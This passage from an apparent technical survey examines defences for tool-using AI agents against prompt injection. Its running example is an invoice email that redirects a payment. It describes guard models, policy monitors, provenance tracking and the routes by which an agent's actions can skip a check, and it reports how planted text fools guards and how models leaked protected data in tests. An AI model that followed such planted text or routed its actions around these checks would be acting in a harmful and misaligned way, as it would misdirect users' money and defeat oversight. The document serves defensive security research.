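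The false positives had a clearer pattern. In 134 of the 307, the guard flagged legitimate use of a sensitive tool, the error that the matched training runs were meant to prevent. In another 79, the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely. A payment agent uses a sensitive tool in nearly every task, so it could trigger many false alarms of the first kind.

### Reading the attacker's text

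A guard needs tool results to connect one step with another, but an attacker may have written some of them. Auto mode therefore withholds tool results from its classifier, while ShadowMem and the two step-level guards read them and rely on training to resist any attack they contain.

Wang and colleagues tested this by planting text aimed at the guard, such as a claim that the security team had already approved the action. The untrained manager copied these claims into its record as part of the user's intent. In the chained-attack tests, when the text targeted both the manager and the judge, the attack success rate against the untrained system rose from 0% to 37.5%. The trained manager recorded the same claims as warning signs, and the attack success rate rose only from 8.3% to 12.5%.

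A record can make an early mistake worse. If the manager accepts a false claim at turn 2, the claim can influence every later verdict, and the judge never reads the original text. A correct warning also stays in the record, which helps against an attacker who waits for suspicious text to drop out of view.

When the injected text was in tool results, attack success stayed at 0%, even for an attacker who could read the record. Wang and colleagues explain that the user's request remains intact in the record, so an instruction that pulls the agent away from it stands out. Removing the user's intent from the record raised average attack success in the injection tests from 0.7% to 7.5%.

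### The invoice

These guards have the evidence that auto mode's classifier lacks. By the time the agent requests `pay(B, 480)`, ShadowMem's manager has received the user's request, the email and the supplier's entry in the register. A good record would include the user's request to pay the invoice, the new account B given in the email, and the account A listed in the register. The prompt for the chained-attack tests also lists payment redirection as a known attack. A judge with that record could well reject the call.

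But the user asked the agent to pay the supplier, so the planted line doesn't divert it from the request. Nothing in the run contradicts the line's explanation either, since the register could be out of date. Wang and colleagues' strongest attacks succeeded with claims of this kind. The judge has to decide whether the email or the register is more believable, and an attacker may change that decision by wording the email better.

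The comparison also depends on what the record contains. If the manager wrote "supplier found in register" and left out the account number, the judge couldn't detect the mismatch. If the agent skipped `lookup_supplier`, there would be nothing to compare, unless a fixed rule required the lookup before any payment.

If the guard rejects the call, ShadowMem stops the run and sends the guard's reason to the operator, who can phone the supplier. With TS-Flow, the agent would receive the reason instead and might then request `pay(A, 480)`. That call is correct in this case, but it would send the money to a closed account if the supplier had really moved.

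## Rules checked by a program at every tool call

An ordinary program can compare the account in the call with the account in the supplier register and block the payment if they differ. A well-written email might mislead ShadowMem's judge, but it doesn't affect this comparison. However, someone has to write the rule in advance, and the program needs a record of earlier calls to apply it.

### A monitor as a state machine

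A rule engine of this kind is a state machine. It reads each event, such as a tool call or result, permits or refuses the event based on its current state, and then updates that state. Fred B. Schneider described the classic version, the security automaton, in 2000. A security automaton ends the run at the first forbidden event, while monitors for agents usually refuse the call and let the agent continue.

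*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a small example called a capability monitor. Its state is the set $C$ of tools that the agent may currently use. The decision function looks only at whether the requested tool $t$ is in the set:

$$\text{mdecide}\;C\;t\;args = \begin{cases}(\text{Allowed},\,C) & \text{if } t \in C\\ (\text{Denied},\,C) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A second function, mnext, updates the set after each step:

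$$\text{mnext}\;C\;\ell = \begin{cases} C \cup \text{grantOn}\,v & \text{after a trusted input } v\\ C \setminus \text{revokeOnU} & \text{after an untrusted read}\\ C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the payment agent starts with the tools `read_mail`, `lookup_supplier` and `pay`, and reading untrusted data removes `pay`. Once the agent has read the email, the monitor refuses `pay(B, 480)`. It also refuses `pay(A, 480)`, because it doesn't check the arguments.

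The study proves that if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call, then an injection cannot reveal any secret that the task itself could not have revealed. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover hijacked actions that leak nothing, such as a payment to the wrong account, although the monitor would block that payment too.

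The user could restore `pay` by approving the payment, but the approval has to cover only that exact call. In one of the study's examples, a user approves an email reply, and the approval permits the next message whatever it contains. An injected call uses the approval to send the user's private data, so the monitor then refuses the reply the user wanted. If the approval covered only the exact reply, the injected call couldn't use it to send anything else.

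### Why a monitor cannot guarantee payment

*Kairos* pointed out that a monitor limited to permitting or refusing calls can enforce only safety properties, such as "never pay an account that is missing from the register". It cannot enforce a liveness property, which requires something to happen at some point, such as "the invoice is eventually paid". The next event could always be the payment, so the monitor never reaches a point where the rule has been broken.

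Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, cite Schneider's work for this limit and accept that it applies to their monitor. They add that a monitor watching a single run can't precisely enforce rules that compare several runs, such as a rule that nothing an outsider receives may depend on the user's secrets.

A deadline would help only with detection. If the company must pay by Friday, a monitor can report on Saturday that the payment is late, but it can't send the money by refusing calls. A monitor that refused every call would satisfy "never pay an unlisted account" without completing any payments, so task completion needs a separate test.

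### What Agenra declares and remembers

A more useful monitor has to check the arguments as well as the tool. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for this. Its decision core is written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid.

Before the agent starts, the developers of the application declare:

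- what arguments each tool takes and what effects it has, for example that a mail tool sends a message to the address in its `recipient` argument;
- which lookup supplies a value that is not yet known, such as an address or account;
- which effects the user permits and which the application permits, with a quota for each permission;
- which sources the application trusts, and who may issue approvals.

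Every effect needs permission from both the user's list and the application's list. If the user permits two messages but the application permits one, the monitor refuses the second.

A value that is unknown at the start of the task has a placeholder, called a slot, which only the designated lookup can fill. Text in an email can't fill the slot, even if the sender presents it as coming from the directory. If the lookup later returns a different value, the monitor invalidates the slot for the rest of the task.

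Between calls, the monitor stores the calls it has allowed and their order, the earlier results that each call used, the contents of the slots, how many times each permission has been used, and the approvals issued and used. It also stores labels that classify the data.

The agent refers to earlier results by handles, which are names for stored values that can't change. When it proposes a call, the monitor retrieves the actual values and checks them against the rules. A permission matches an effect with action $\alpha'$, resource $r$ and arguments $x$ if

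$$\alpha' = \alpha \;\wedge\; r \in G(\mathcal{R}) \;\wedge\; \text{keys}(x) \subseteq K \;\wedge\; \chi(x)$$

The action must be the permitted one, $\alpha$. After $G$ replaces each slot with its stored value, the resource must be on the permitted list $\mathcal{R}$. The argument names must belong to the allowed set $K$, and the arguments must satisfy any further conditions $\chi$, such as a maximum amount. If the call passes, the monitor counts it against the quota and the harness runs the tool.

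The slot works much like a shadow stack. The monitor gets the correct value from a designated source, stores it where the agent can't write, and checks that the value in the tool call equals it.

### Three rules for the invoice

Suppose the company writes these rules for `pay(account, amount)`:

1. The account must equal the one that `lookup_supplier` returned in this run.
2. Payments may not exceed 2,000 euros in a day.
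3. A payment above 1,000 euros needs a person's approval for that exact account and amount.

The company has already paid out 1,200 euros today. The good and bad runs share their first two calls.

| Call | Check | Verdict | Account stored | Paid today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | none | 1,200 |
| `read_mail` | No payment rule applies | Allowed | none | 1,200 |
| `lookup_supplier` | Designated lookup | Allowed | A | 1,200 |
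| Good run: `pay(A, 480)` | A = A, total 1,680, below 1,000 | Allowed | A | 1,680 |
| Bad run: `pay(B, 480)` | B ≠ A | Refused | A | 1,200 |

The monitor blocks a payment to account B whether the model followed the planted line, made a mistake, or tried to steal the money. If the agent skips the lookup, no account is stored and the monitor blocks every payment.

Each successful payment changes the state, so the monitor may refuse a call that it allowed a moment earlier. If the agent requests `pay(A, 480)` a second time, the monitor refuses because the total would reach 2,160 euros, which is over the daily limit. This limit also restricts an agent that splits a large payment into small ones to avoid the approval rule.

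Agenra can express the account rule with a slot, and it supports approval of exact calls. Its quotas count calls instead of euros and don't reset each day, so the daily limit would need an extension.

The account rule also requires the application to identify the supplier. Agenra fixes the lookup's arguments before the run, so the user might have to pick the supplier from a list. If the agent took the name from the email instead, an attacker could write an email that names a different supplier from the register.

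The amount still comes from the invoice, so an invoice inflated to 790 euros would pass all three rules, though the money would go to the real supplier.

### Checking the rules before the agent runs

Quotas can interact in unexpected ways. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task in which an agent is allowed to delete two files, x and y, once each. The first permission covers y and the second covers x. For each call, the monitor uses the first matching permission with quota left, so the agent can delete x and then y.

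If a developer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting x uses up that permission, and the remaining permission doesn't cover y. The change therefore blocks the legitimate sequence of deleting x and then y. It also lets the agent delete x twice, once under each permission, which is supposed to be forbidden.

A better method for choosing which permission to use wouldn't always help. Suppose one permission lets the agent delete either x or y, but not both, another does the same for x and z, and the agent starts by deleting x. If the monitor uses up the first permission, it must later block the deletion of y, and if it uses up the second, it must block the deletion of z. The right choice depends on which file the agent will need to delete next, and the monitor doesn't have that information.

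Agenra therefore checks a proposed change before the developer installs it. It tries to prove that the new rules permit every sequence of calls that the old ones did. The team wrote 51 changes to test this. The checks certified all 21 that kept every old sequence and none of the 30 that lost one. These results don't measure how often real changes would pass. The checks also certified one real change, in which Dyad, an open-source app builder, raised a message quota from five to ten.

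A certified change can still be unsafe. In the paper's main example, an agent sends a report to one person once. Raising the sending quota to two still allows every sequence that was allowed before, but it also allows a second message.

Agenra can also test in advance whether the rules leave any way to finish the task. Its analyser tries every sequence of calls up to a chosen length, using a supplied list of possible tool results, and looks for both forbidden and useful outcomes. In the report example, no sequence of five events delivered the report, but a sequence of six events did. Finding such a sequence shows that the agent can finish the task but doesn't guarantee that it will. The search took 0.8 seconds for six events and 154 seconds for eight, so it suits only small workflows.

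### What is proved and what is trusted

The Lean proofs cover the decision core, and each of them depends on something outside it.

| Lean proves that | The application must ensure that |
|---|---|
| No permission exceeds its quota | Each tool has only its declared effects |
| A stored address came from the designated lookup | The directory contains the right address |
| Each approval permits one exact call, once | The reviewer judged that call correctly |
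| Only calls that pass the checks change the monitor's counters | The Python code around the core runs exactly the call that Lean checked |

The proofs also assume that the monitor handles one call at a time. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that can run arbitrary Python code in the monitor's process, because Agenra's separation between agent and monitor doesn't isolate such code. Whether the monitor meets Anderson's requirement that it be tamper-proof therefore depends on how the company deploys it.

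### FORGE and Tether

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a monitor called FORGE, whose rules are written in Datalog, a language from database research. A Datalog rule states that a conclusion holds whenever all its conditions hold:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

This rule denies action `a` if `a` is a protected call that nobody has approved. A denial overrides any permission. Evaluating standard Datalog rules on a finite set of facts always finishes, so the check can't run forever while the agent waits.

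FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it, so a rule can require that an approval belongs to the same agent session as the action. Palumbo and colleagues tested such a rule on a drug-safety system in which agents needed a supervisor's approval before they queried a US government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

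Tether is designed for commands such as `python3 setup.py`, whose text doesn't show what they will do. It runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds its network traffic at a proxy. It translates these into 11 kinds of action, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent; otherwise it discards them.

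In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because its state records that the report now contains confidential data.

Tether's rules are also written in Lean. The team proved that its 24-rule test policy satisfies seven general requirements for runs of any length, including that data labelled secret never leaves the local network. These proofs concern the 11 abstract actions. The team used automated tests and an attacking agent to check the translation from operating-system requests to these actions. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team fixed gaps.

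The three systems were tested on different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable.

| | Agenra | FORGE | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Sending a report, with two open models as agents | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent | Replayed runs from two coding benchmarks |
| Attacks | Unauthorised sends fell from 16 to 0 in 40 attacked runs | Success fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Blocked all 344 attack runs in scope |
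| Legitimate work | 15 of 40 attacked runs completed the task, the same as without a guard | Completion without attacks fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | Blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs |
| Time | 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds for 3 to 5 calls, tools included | Mean run rose from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds | Tracing slowed the experiments considerably |

In Agenra's trials, a guard the team wrote by hand in ordinary code also stopped every unauthorised send. The trials therefore don't show that Agenra blocks more attacks than careful programming does. Agenra's advantage is that developers can analyse the rules before installing them. In separate trials with newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard.

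FORGE's effect on task completion depends heavily on the policy. Under a stricter policy, which refused consequential calls once untrusted content had entered the agent's context, the agent completed only 33.2% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Both policies blocked some harmless tasks because their rules don't distinguish legitimate exceptions from attacks.

Rules can also help an agent finish its work. Palumbo and colleagues translated the written policies of a customer-service benchmark into Datalog, and whenever their monitor, FORGE, blocked a call, it returned an explanation to the agent. Averaged over three models, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The benchmark rewards agents for following those same policies, which gives the monitor an advantage it wouldn't have on every task. Airline results varied by model, with GPT-5.2 rising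 from 63.0% to 77.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview falling from 82.5% to 81.0%. The median check took less than a millisecond.

Tether's perfect score covers only runs whose actions it could trace and model. The team also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so new tasks could produce more misses or false alarms. The runs were recordings, so the evaluation didn't test whether an agent would have recovered after an action was blocked.

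On the same recordings, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 91.6% of the attack runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When given Tether's policy as text, it blocked 89.2% of the attack runs and 3.5% of the harmless ones. Both versions missed attacks hidden inside scripts because they read the command without running it.

Most of Tether's 74 false alarms were arguably justified. In 50 of them, the agent had edited a protected file that the task didn't mention. Another 17 came from commands, such as a search through every file on the computer, that opened secret files without necessarily using their contents.

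FORGE receives the arguments of each tool call, so it could apply the account rule in the invoice example. Tether's actions describe files and network hosts, so `pay(A, 480)` and `pay(B, 480)` would probably both appear as data sent to the bank.

### When correct enforcement gives a wrong result

A monitor can enforce only the rules it is given, and Agenra's developers found a gap in theirs during testing. Their original policy said that the agent could send only public data to the right person, but it didn't require the data to come from the report. When they replayed calls recorded in their trials, the policy allowed five messages with content from elsewhere. A new rule rejected all five and still allowed the legitimate deliveries. But an agent could get around that rule by passing an attacker's text through the step that prepares the report and then sending the result, so another rule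 was needed to prevent this.

Declaring a tool's effects incorrectly causes a similar failure. In another Agenra test, a tool that deleted several items was registered with fewer effects than it had, and the monitor allowed a deletion that the policy didn't cover.

The directory can also be wrong. If an attacker changes the supplier's entry from A to B, the lookup stores B, and the monitor permits `pay(B, 480)` even though the program and the proof have no faults. This could happen without a break-in if suppliers can edit their own bank details through a website. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* makes the same point that a calendar is not a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders.

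An authorised call may still fail. Suppose the monitor permits `pay(A, 480)` and the connection to the bank breaks before an answer arrives. Agenra still counts the call against the quota, because the payment may have gone through. If the quota is one payment, the agent can't try again, and someone has to check with the bank. Dyad instead stops counting a message against its quota if the call fails. That is reasonable for chat messages, but for payments it could let an agent pay the same invoice twice.

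Some attacks break no rule about accounts, files or hosts. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit a program can insert malicious code into it. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one of their two benchmarks and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. A company could add a guard model to handle these cases, but the guarantee would then depend on the guard model's accuracy.

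### Who writes the rules

Application developers write Agenra's policy, and Shivakumar and colleagues haven't studied how easy developers would find this. According to Sistla and colleagues, the security community took around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an older access-control system for Linux. Ordinary users may find writing policies even harder, as the weak results of the standing rules in Yan's experiment suggest.

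Researchers have therefore tried to generate policies automatically. Zhou and Zhang survey several approaches:

- ShieldAgent extracts rules from an organisation's policy documents.
- Conseca uses a language model to write a policy for each task from context that the developer has marked as trusted.
- MiniScope selects the permissions that the agent's proposed plan requires.
- Progent checks conditions on each tool call and its arguments, and requires approval before a policy becomes more permissive.

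Conseca's restriction to trusted context matters because, if the model that writes the policy also read the supplier's email, the planted line could end up in the rules. Progent's approval step protects against a similar risk, that an agent could be led to widen its own permissions. Agenra's example of the two files shows that a wider permission can also stop a later call that used to work, so approving one may require checking more than the new permission itself.

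Generating rules automatically can reduce the work, but the rules may not match what people meant. FORGE can use a language model to translate written instructions into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may leave out a condition or invent one, so they recommend checking that every requirement in the text has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. The translation can also fail because the original instructions were ambiguous, and then a person has to decide what they mean.

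For Tether, a language model proposed rules, the team tested them on benchmark runs, and Lean checked them against the seven general requirements. This divides the work sensibly between a model, which can draft 24 detailed rules with long lists of exceptions, and people, who write and review a few short statements that must always hold. For the payment agent, one statement would be that money goes only to accounts in the register. Lean could then prove that a complicated set of generated rules never allows payments to other accounts, or a search could find a sequence of calls that breaks the statement. The company would still have to decide who may change the register.

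## Tracking where each argument came from

Agenra blocks `pay(B, 480)` because B doesn't match the account it has stored, A. A monitor can also block the payment without storing the right account, if B came from an email and the rules don't let emails supply account numbers. To apply such a rule, the monitor needs provenance, a record of which source each value came from and how far the company trusts that source. The monitor can use the same record to stop the agent from sending private data to the wrong recipient.

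### Data the agent may read but not send

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied tool calls that are valid in form but send data the recipient has no permission to receive. For example, an agent may need a customer's occupation to route a support request, but may not be allowed to pass it to a marketing service. Ordinary tool permissions don't catch this because they restrict which tools the agent may call, not which data it may put in the arguments.

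The researchers gave five DeepSeek and Claude models an invented customer profile and the routine task of drafting a product offer. Most sessions also included a memo claiming that the offer required the profile data. In 60 of 120 sessions, the model copied at least one of four protected values (age, gender, income bracket and occupation) into the arguments. In those 60 sessions, it leaked an average of 3.25 of the four.

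Telling the models about the privacy policy reduced leaks but didn't reliably prevent them. The leak rate was 67% when the prompt didn't mention the policy and 27% with the strictest wording. With that wording, neither DeepSeek model leaked anything, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions.

Dong and colleagues define a violation in terms of a piece of data $d$, its source $s$, the task's purpose $p$, the recipient $r$ and the argument field $f$.

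$$\text{Violation} = \text{present}(d) \wedge \text{generated}(d, f) \wedge \neg\,\text{allow}(s, d, p, r, f)$$

The model has put data from its context in a field where the policy doesn't allow that data. The same occupation can therefore be acceptable in one call and forbidden in another.

### One call through the monitor

Suppose the model calls the offer tool and includes the occupation "nurse". The monitor handles the call as follows.

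1. It looks up the tool in a register. The entry fixes where the tool sends data and which arguments it accepts, so the model can't change the destination by writing a different one. The monitor rejects unknown tools and unlisted arguments.
2. It goes through every value in the arguments, including nested ones, and finds that "nurse" matches a protected value from the customer profile.
3. It compares the permissions attached to that value with the tool's destination, the argument field and the purpose of the current task. The purpose comes from the application, so the memo's claim has no effect. The profile data isn't cleared for marketing, and the monitor blocks the call.
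4. If every value had passed, the monitor would have forwarded the object it had just checked, and nothing else.

The monitor can also prompt a person to confirm a call, or remove or transform a value. When several decisions are possible, it applies the strictest. In the main configuration, it only blocks or permits calls.

The monitor also recognises some derived values. If the company registers a rule that turns an income of $175,000 into the customer tier "premium", the monitor treats "premium" as income data. It can then allow the word in a financing task and block it in a marketing task, even though the income itself appears in neither.

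### Why the checked call must be the executed call

A harness may submit one set of arguments for approval and then run a different set. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, the log can show a properly approved payment to account A when the money went to account B.

Forwarding only the checked object closes this gap. When a person has to confirm a call, the monitor also ties the confirmation to a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the complete call. Any change to an argument produces a different digest, which invalidates the confirmation.

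A call's effect can change even if its text doesn't. For example, `pay(supplier_17, 480)` names a supplier instead of an account. If someone changes the supplier's account in the register between the check and the payment, the same call pays a different account, and a digest of the call alone won't reveal the change.

### Four records of one call

Dong and colleagues' monitor records four versions of each payload, because an investigator can easily mistake one for another.

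| Record | Contents | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | The arguments the model wrote | Whether the model tried to send forbidden data |
| Enforced | What the monitor let through, after any changes | Whether the monitor applied its rules correctly |
| Executed | What the harness actually ran | Whether the approved call was the one that ran |
| Received | What arrived at the destination | Whether forbidden data reached the recipient |

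The 60 leaks in the model experiment are evidence only of attempted disclosure, because the researchers captured the arguments before execution and no recipient got the data. If the enforced and executed records of a call differ, something changed the call after the check.

The received record is the hardest to obtain. In the tests, the destination was a dummy program on the same computer, so the researchers could read what reached it. A company can't normally look inside its bank's systems, so it would have to rely on the bank's receipt. A transfer that bypassed the monitor would appear in none of the first three records, so evidence of it would have to come from another source, such as the operating system's kernel.

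The tests of the monitor itself were very small. In 12 sessions with copied profile data, it blocked all 12 calls. In a second test, where the policy permitted some uses of the occupation, it blocked nine forbidden calls and executed three permitted ones. No forbidden value reached the dummy program. These results show that the code follows its rules on prepared calls, but Dong and colleagues say that measuring its effectiveness would require testing it inside a working agent.

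### Labels that spread

Searching for known values works only while the values stay recognisable. Information-flow control instead labels each value when it enters the system and carries the label through every later step. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in FIDES, a system from Microsoft.

FIDES uses an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read the data. When it combines two values, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

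$$\text{trusted} \sqcup \text{untrusted} = \text{untrusted}$$

$$\{\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}\} \sqcup \{\text{Ben}, \text{Cem}\} = \{\text{Ben}\}$$

A summary of two documents is therefore untrusted if either document is, and only people who may read both documents may read it.

FIDES gives a language model's output the combined label of everything in the model's context, because it can't tell which parts the model used. This soon becomes a problem, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes. After the agent reads one email from outside, everything it writes is labeled untrusted, so a rule that only trusted calls may move money would block every payment.

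FIDES avoids some of this by hiding untrusted results from the main model. The model receives a variable name in place of the email's text. It can pass the variable to another tool, and the harness fills in the value with its label still attached. If the task requires reading the email, a second, quarantined model without tools reads it and puts its answer in another variable. The main model may inspect a yes-or-no answer, since one bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction.

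On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic GPT-4o agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its label checks on. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so a company could expect a similar result only if it labelled its own data equally well.

### Fixing the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, settles the whole plan before the agent reads anything from outside. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program. A quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted text but can't change the program. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

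```
mail     = read_mail()
amount   = quarantined_model("amount due", mail)
supplier = quarantined_model("supplier name", mail)
account  = lookup_supplier(supplier)
pay(account, amount)
```

The planted line can't add a step, because the privileged model never reads it, but it can still change a value that a step uses. If the privileged model had written a program that takes the account from the email, the agent would follow the plan and pay account B. CaMeL therefore attaches a "capability" to each value, which here means a record of where the value came from and who may receive it. A policy for each tool checks these records before the call runs.

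SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, also fixes the plan first, and extends the protection to an agent's memory. In their example, an agent stores an invoice with an attacker's account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA keeps the original label with the stored invoice, so the account number is still untrusted on Tuesday. The planner gets only a description of what the agent has stored.

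### Tying permission to one action

Tracking the source of each argument doesn't determine whether the call should happen at all. For example, an email could claim that the first transfer failed and ask for another, and every argument of the second payment would be correct. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents CXI, a system that checks both where the arguments came from and whether the call should happen.

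CXI divides a tool's arguments into classes. Protected fields, such as a recipient or an approval status, determine what the call does. Text that an attacker could have influenced can't fill these fields directly, but trusted code can turn such text into a "typed release", a validated value that can fill only one field. For example, a file path from an error log may fill the path field, but it can't choose the tool or mark the action as approved.

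Some arguments are instructions to another program, such as a database command or a change to source code. For these, CXI authorises the exact effect on the target in its current state, then records the call, its authorisations and the target's state in a manifest. Before running the call, the harness must use up a one-time permission tied to that manifest. If the recorded state includes the supplier register, an edit to the register between the check and the payment invalidates the manifest. The second payment requested by the email would need its own permission.

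Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with partial versions on 20 attack cases written to test these checks. A version that roughly tracked the source of each argument rejected 12, and CXI rejected all 20. Both allowed the six legitimate cases. CXI requires a lot of policy work. The policies for the 24 tools and other endpoints in the evaluation covered 149 fields, and a first audit found 18 faults in them, nine of them serious.

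### The cost in completed tasks

All four systems reportedly stopped all or nearly all attacks in the main tests. They differ more in how much work the agent could still finish.

| System | Test | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o, average of four suites | 84.3% | 50.0% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3 | 84% | 77% |
| SPA | AgentDojo | 53.0% (same planner, no label checks) | 29.0% |
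| CXI | 400 coding tasks | Not measured | 57.8% |

The CaMeL figures come from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Its small loss is partly due to a stronger model. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which handled the hidden variables better.

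The losses are largest when untrusted data has to determine the agent's actions. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the basic agent completed 98.8% without checks, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the label rules are meant to prevent. Girrens and Wang give the same reason for most of SPA's losses.

CXI's 57.8% completion rate doesn't show how much, if at all, CXI reduced task completion, because Santos-Grueiro didn't run the same tasks without it. Of the 169 failures, 73 came from model output that the system couldn't parse, 35 from authorised actions that didn't achieve the task, and only 61 from readable proposals that weren't authorised. On AgentDojo, the agents safely completed 199 of 720 runs, but that total combines six defence configurations.

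An attacker who knows the defence might succeed more often than a fixed benchmark suggests. Narisetty and colleagues adapted an attack to the rule-based system Progent and found that attack success stayed low, but they used one small model and didn't test CaMeL or FIDES.

### The invoice

In the bad run, the account number in `pay(B, 480)` is labeled "email". The policy doesn't allow emails to supply the `account` argument, so the monitor blocks the payment. If the supplier really has changed banks, an employee can confirm this and enter account B personally, which gives the number a trusted source.

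The good run can fail the policy check even if the policy accepts an amount from the email and requires a trusted source only for the account. FIDES gives a tool's result the combined label of its inputs, so if the agent took the supplier's name from the email and passed it to `lookup_supplier`, account A comes back untrusted.

As with Agenra, the user can avoid this by identifying the supplier. The company could instead trust every account in the register, regardless of where the supplier's name came from. The legitimate payment would then go through, but so would a payment to another registered supplier named in the email.

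Dong and colleagues' monitor identifies sources by matching values, which would cause another problem. A legitimate invoice usually prints the supplier's account number, so account A would match both the email and the register. Because the strictest decision wins, the monitor would probably block the correct payment.

### When the model rewrites a value

The label on account B is reliable because the harness can copy the number without changing it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that traditional tracking follows exact values through a program's memory, but agents often paraphrase, summarise or translate what they read.

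Suppose the invoice lists 400 euros plus 20% tax but leaves out the total. The model calculates 480, which appears nowhere in the email. A monitor that searches for known values finds no source for it unless someone has registered this calculation in advance. As Narisetty and colleagues note, a monitor with access only to tool inputs and outputs can't observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument.

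Comparing outputs doesn't easily show where an argument came from either. Dong and colleagues changed only the customer's income and found that the model's arguments changed in 58 of 60 comparisons. But the arguments also differed in all 120 comparisons where the income stayed the same, mostly because the model worded its text differently each time. The product tier, the field that mattered, never changed. A monitor given a single call has no repeated runs to compare.

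Data can also influence an action without appearing in it. An agent might read a confidential takeover plan and then book a meeting room in one of two cities. The booking contains no text from the plan, but the choice of city could reveal the target. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES deliberately doesn't track secrets through such decisions. Costa and colleagues explain that tracking them this way would in practice forbid almost any publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret.

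A monitor outside the model can therefore either give the output the labels of all the inputs, which blocks some legitimate calls, or drop some labels and risk missing a real influence. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined model calls in 2,103 groups of open-source projects and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible influence on the output. So labelling everything is usually right, but one unnecessary "untrusted" label is enough to block a payment.

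Their tool, Sightline, tries to remove the unnecessary labels using the model's attention, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A model can attend to an input without using it, and an input that gets little attention can still determine the answer, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use. When set to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels. For a closed model, it can run the recorded text through an open one instead, with about the same accuracy.

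In a test with an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the integrity policy. But the 1% miss rate is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to calibrate the tool. An attacker can write an email unlike any of them, so the miss rate could be higher under attack.

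## Which actions reach the check at all

A monitor that labels account B "email" can stop the payment only if the payment passes through the monitor. Anderson required a reference monitor to check every access, but an agent can act by many routes, and most monitors cover only a few. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) presents a framework that measures which actions a control inspects, but not how well the control judges them.

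### Fifteen routes to an effect

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect and group them into nine families. Several involve a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to an agent, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

| Family | Routes |
|---|---|
| Inside the harness process | A tool that changes only data in memory; a tool that opens files or connections itself |
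| Started processes | A command that finishes during the tool call; a background process that outlives it |
| Network connections | A direct connection to an outside service; a connection through a helper program on the same computer |
| Remote tool server | A tool call over HTTP, the protocol of the web |
| Local tool server | A tool call through the server's input and output pipes; a tool call over another local channel |
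| Nested call | A tool that itself calls a tool server |
| Delegation | A task passed to another agent |
| Deferred work | A job handed to a scheduler or other system service |
| Outside tool dispatch | An effect that the harness produces from the model's ordinary text; a protocol request other than a tool call; a request from a tool server back to the harness |

How much a check on a tool call covers depends on how the command runs. If the command ends before the call returns, the check covers everything the command does. A background process may keep working for hours, and no new check runs when it later does something different. A scheduled job is even harder to trace, because a program outside the harness eventually runs it.

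The researchers compiled the list in discussion with two AI models, all proposing routes and reviewing one another's proposals. Nothing proves that the list is complete.

### Eight placements

An action is *checked* if its route crosses a point where the control makes a decision. It is *bypassed* if its route crosses no such point and nothing else stops it. It is *prevented* if something outside the policy blocks the route, such as a network filter that refuses all direct connections. Some outcomes are conditional because they depend on how a company connects the parts.

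Toyoda and colleagues derived the outcome for each route under eight placements. In this table, a gateway is a program between the harness and its tool servers that inspects the traffic.

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Conditional | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
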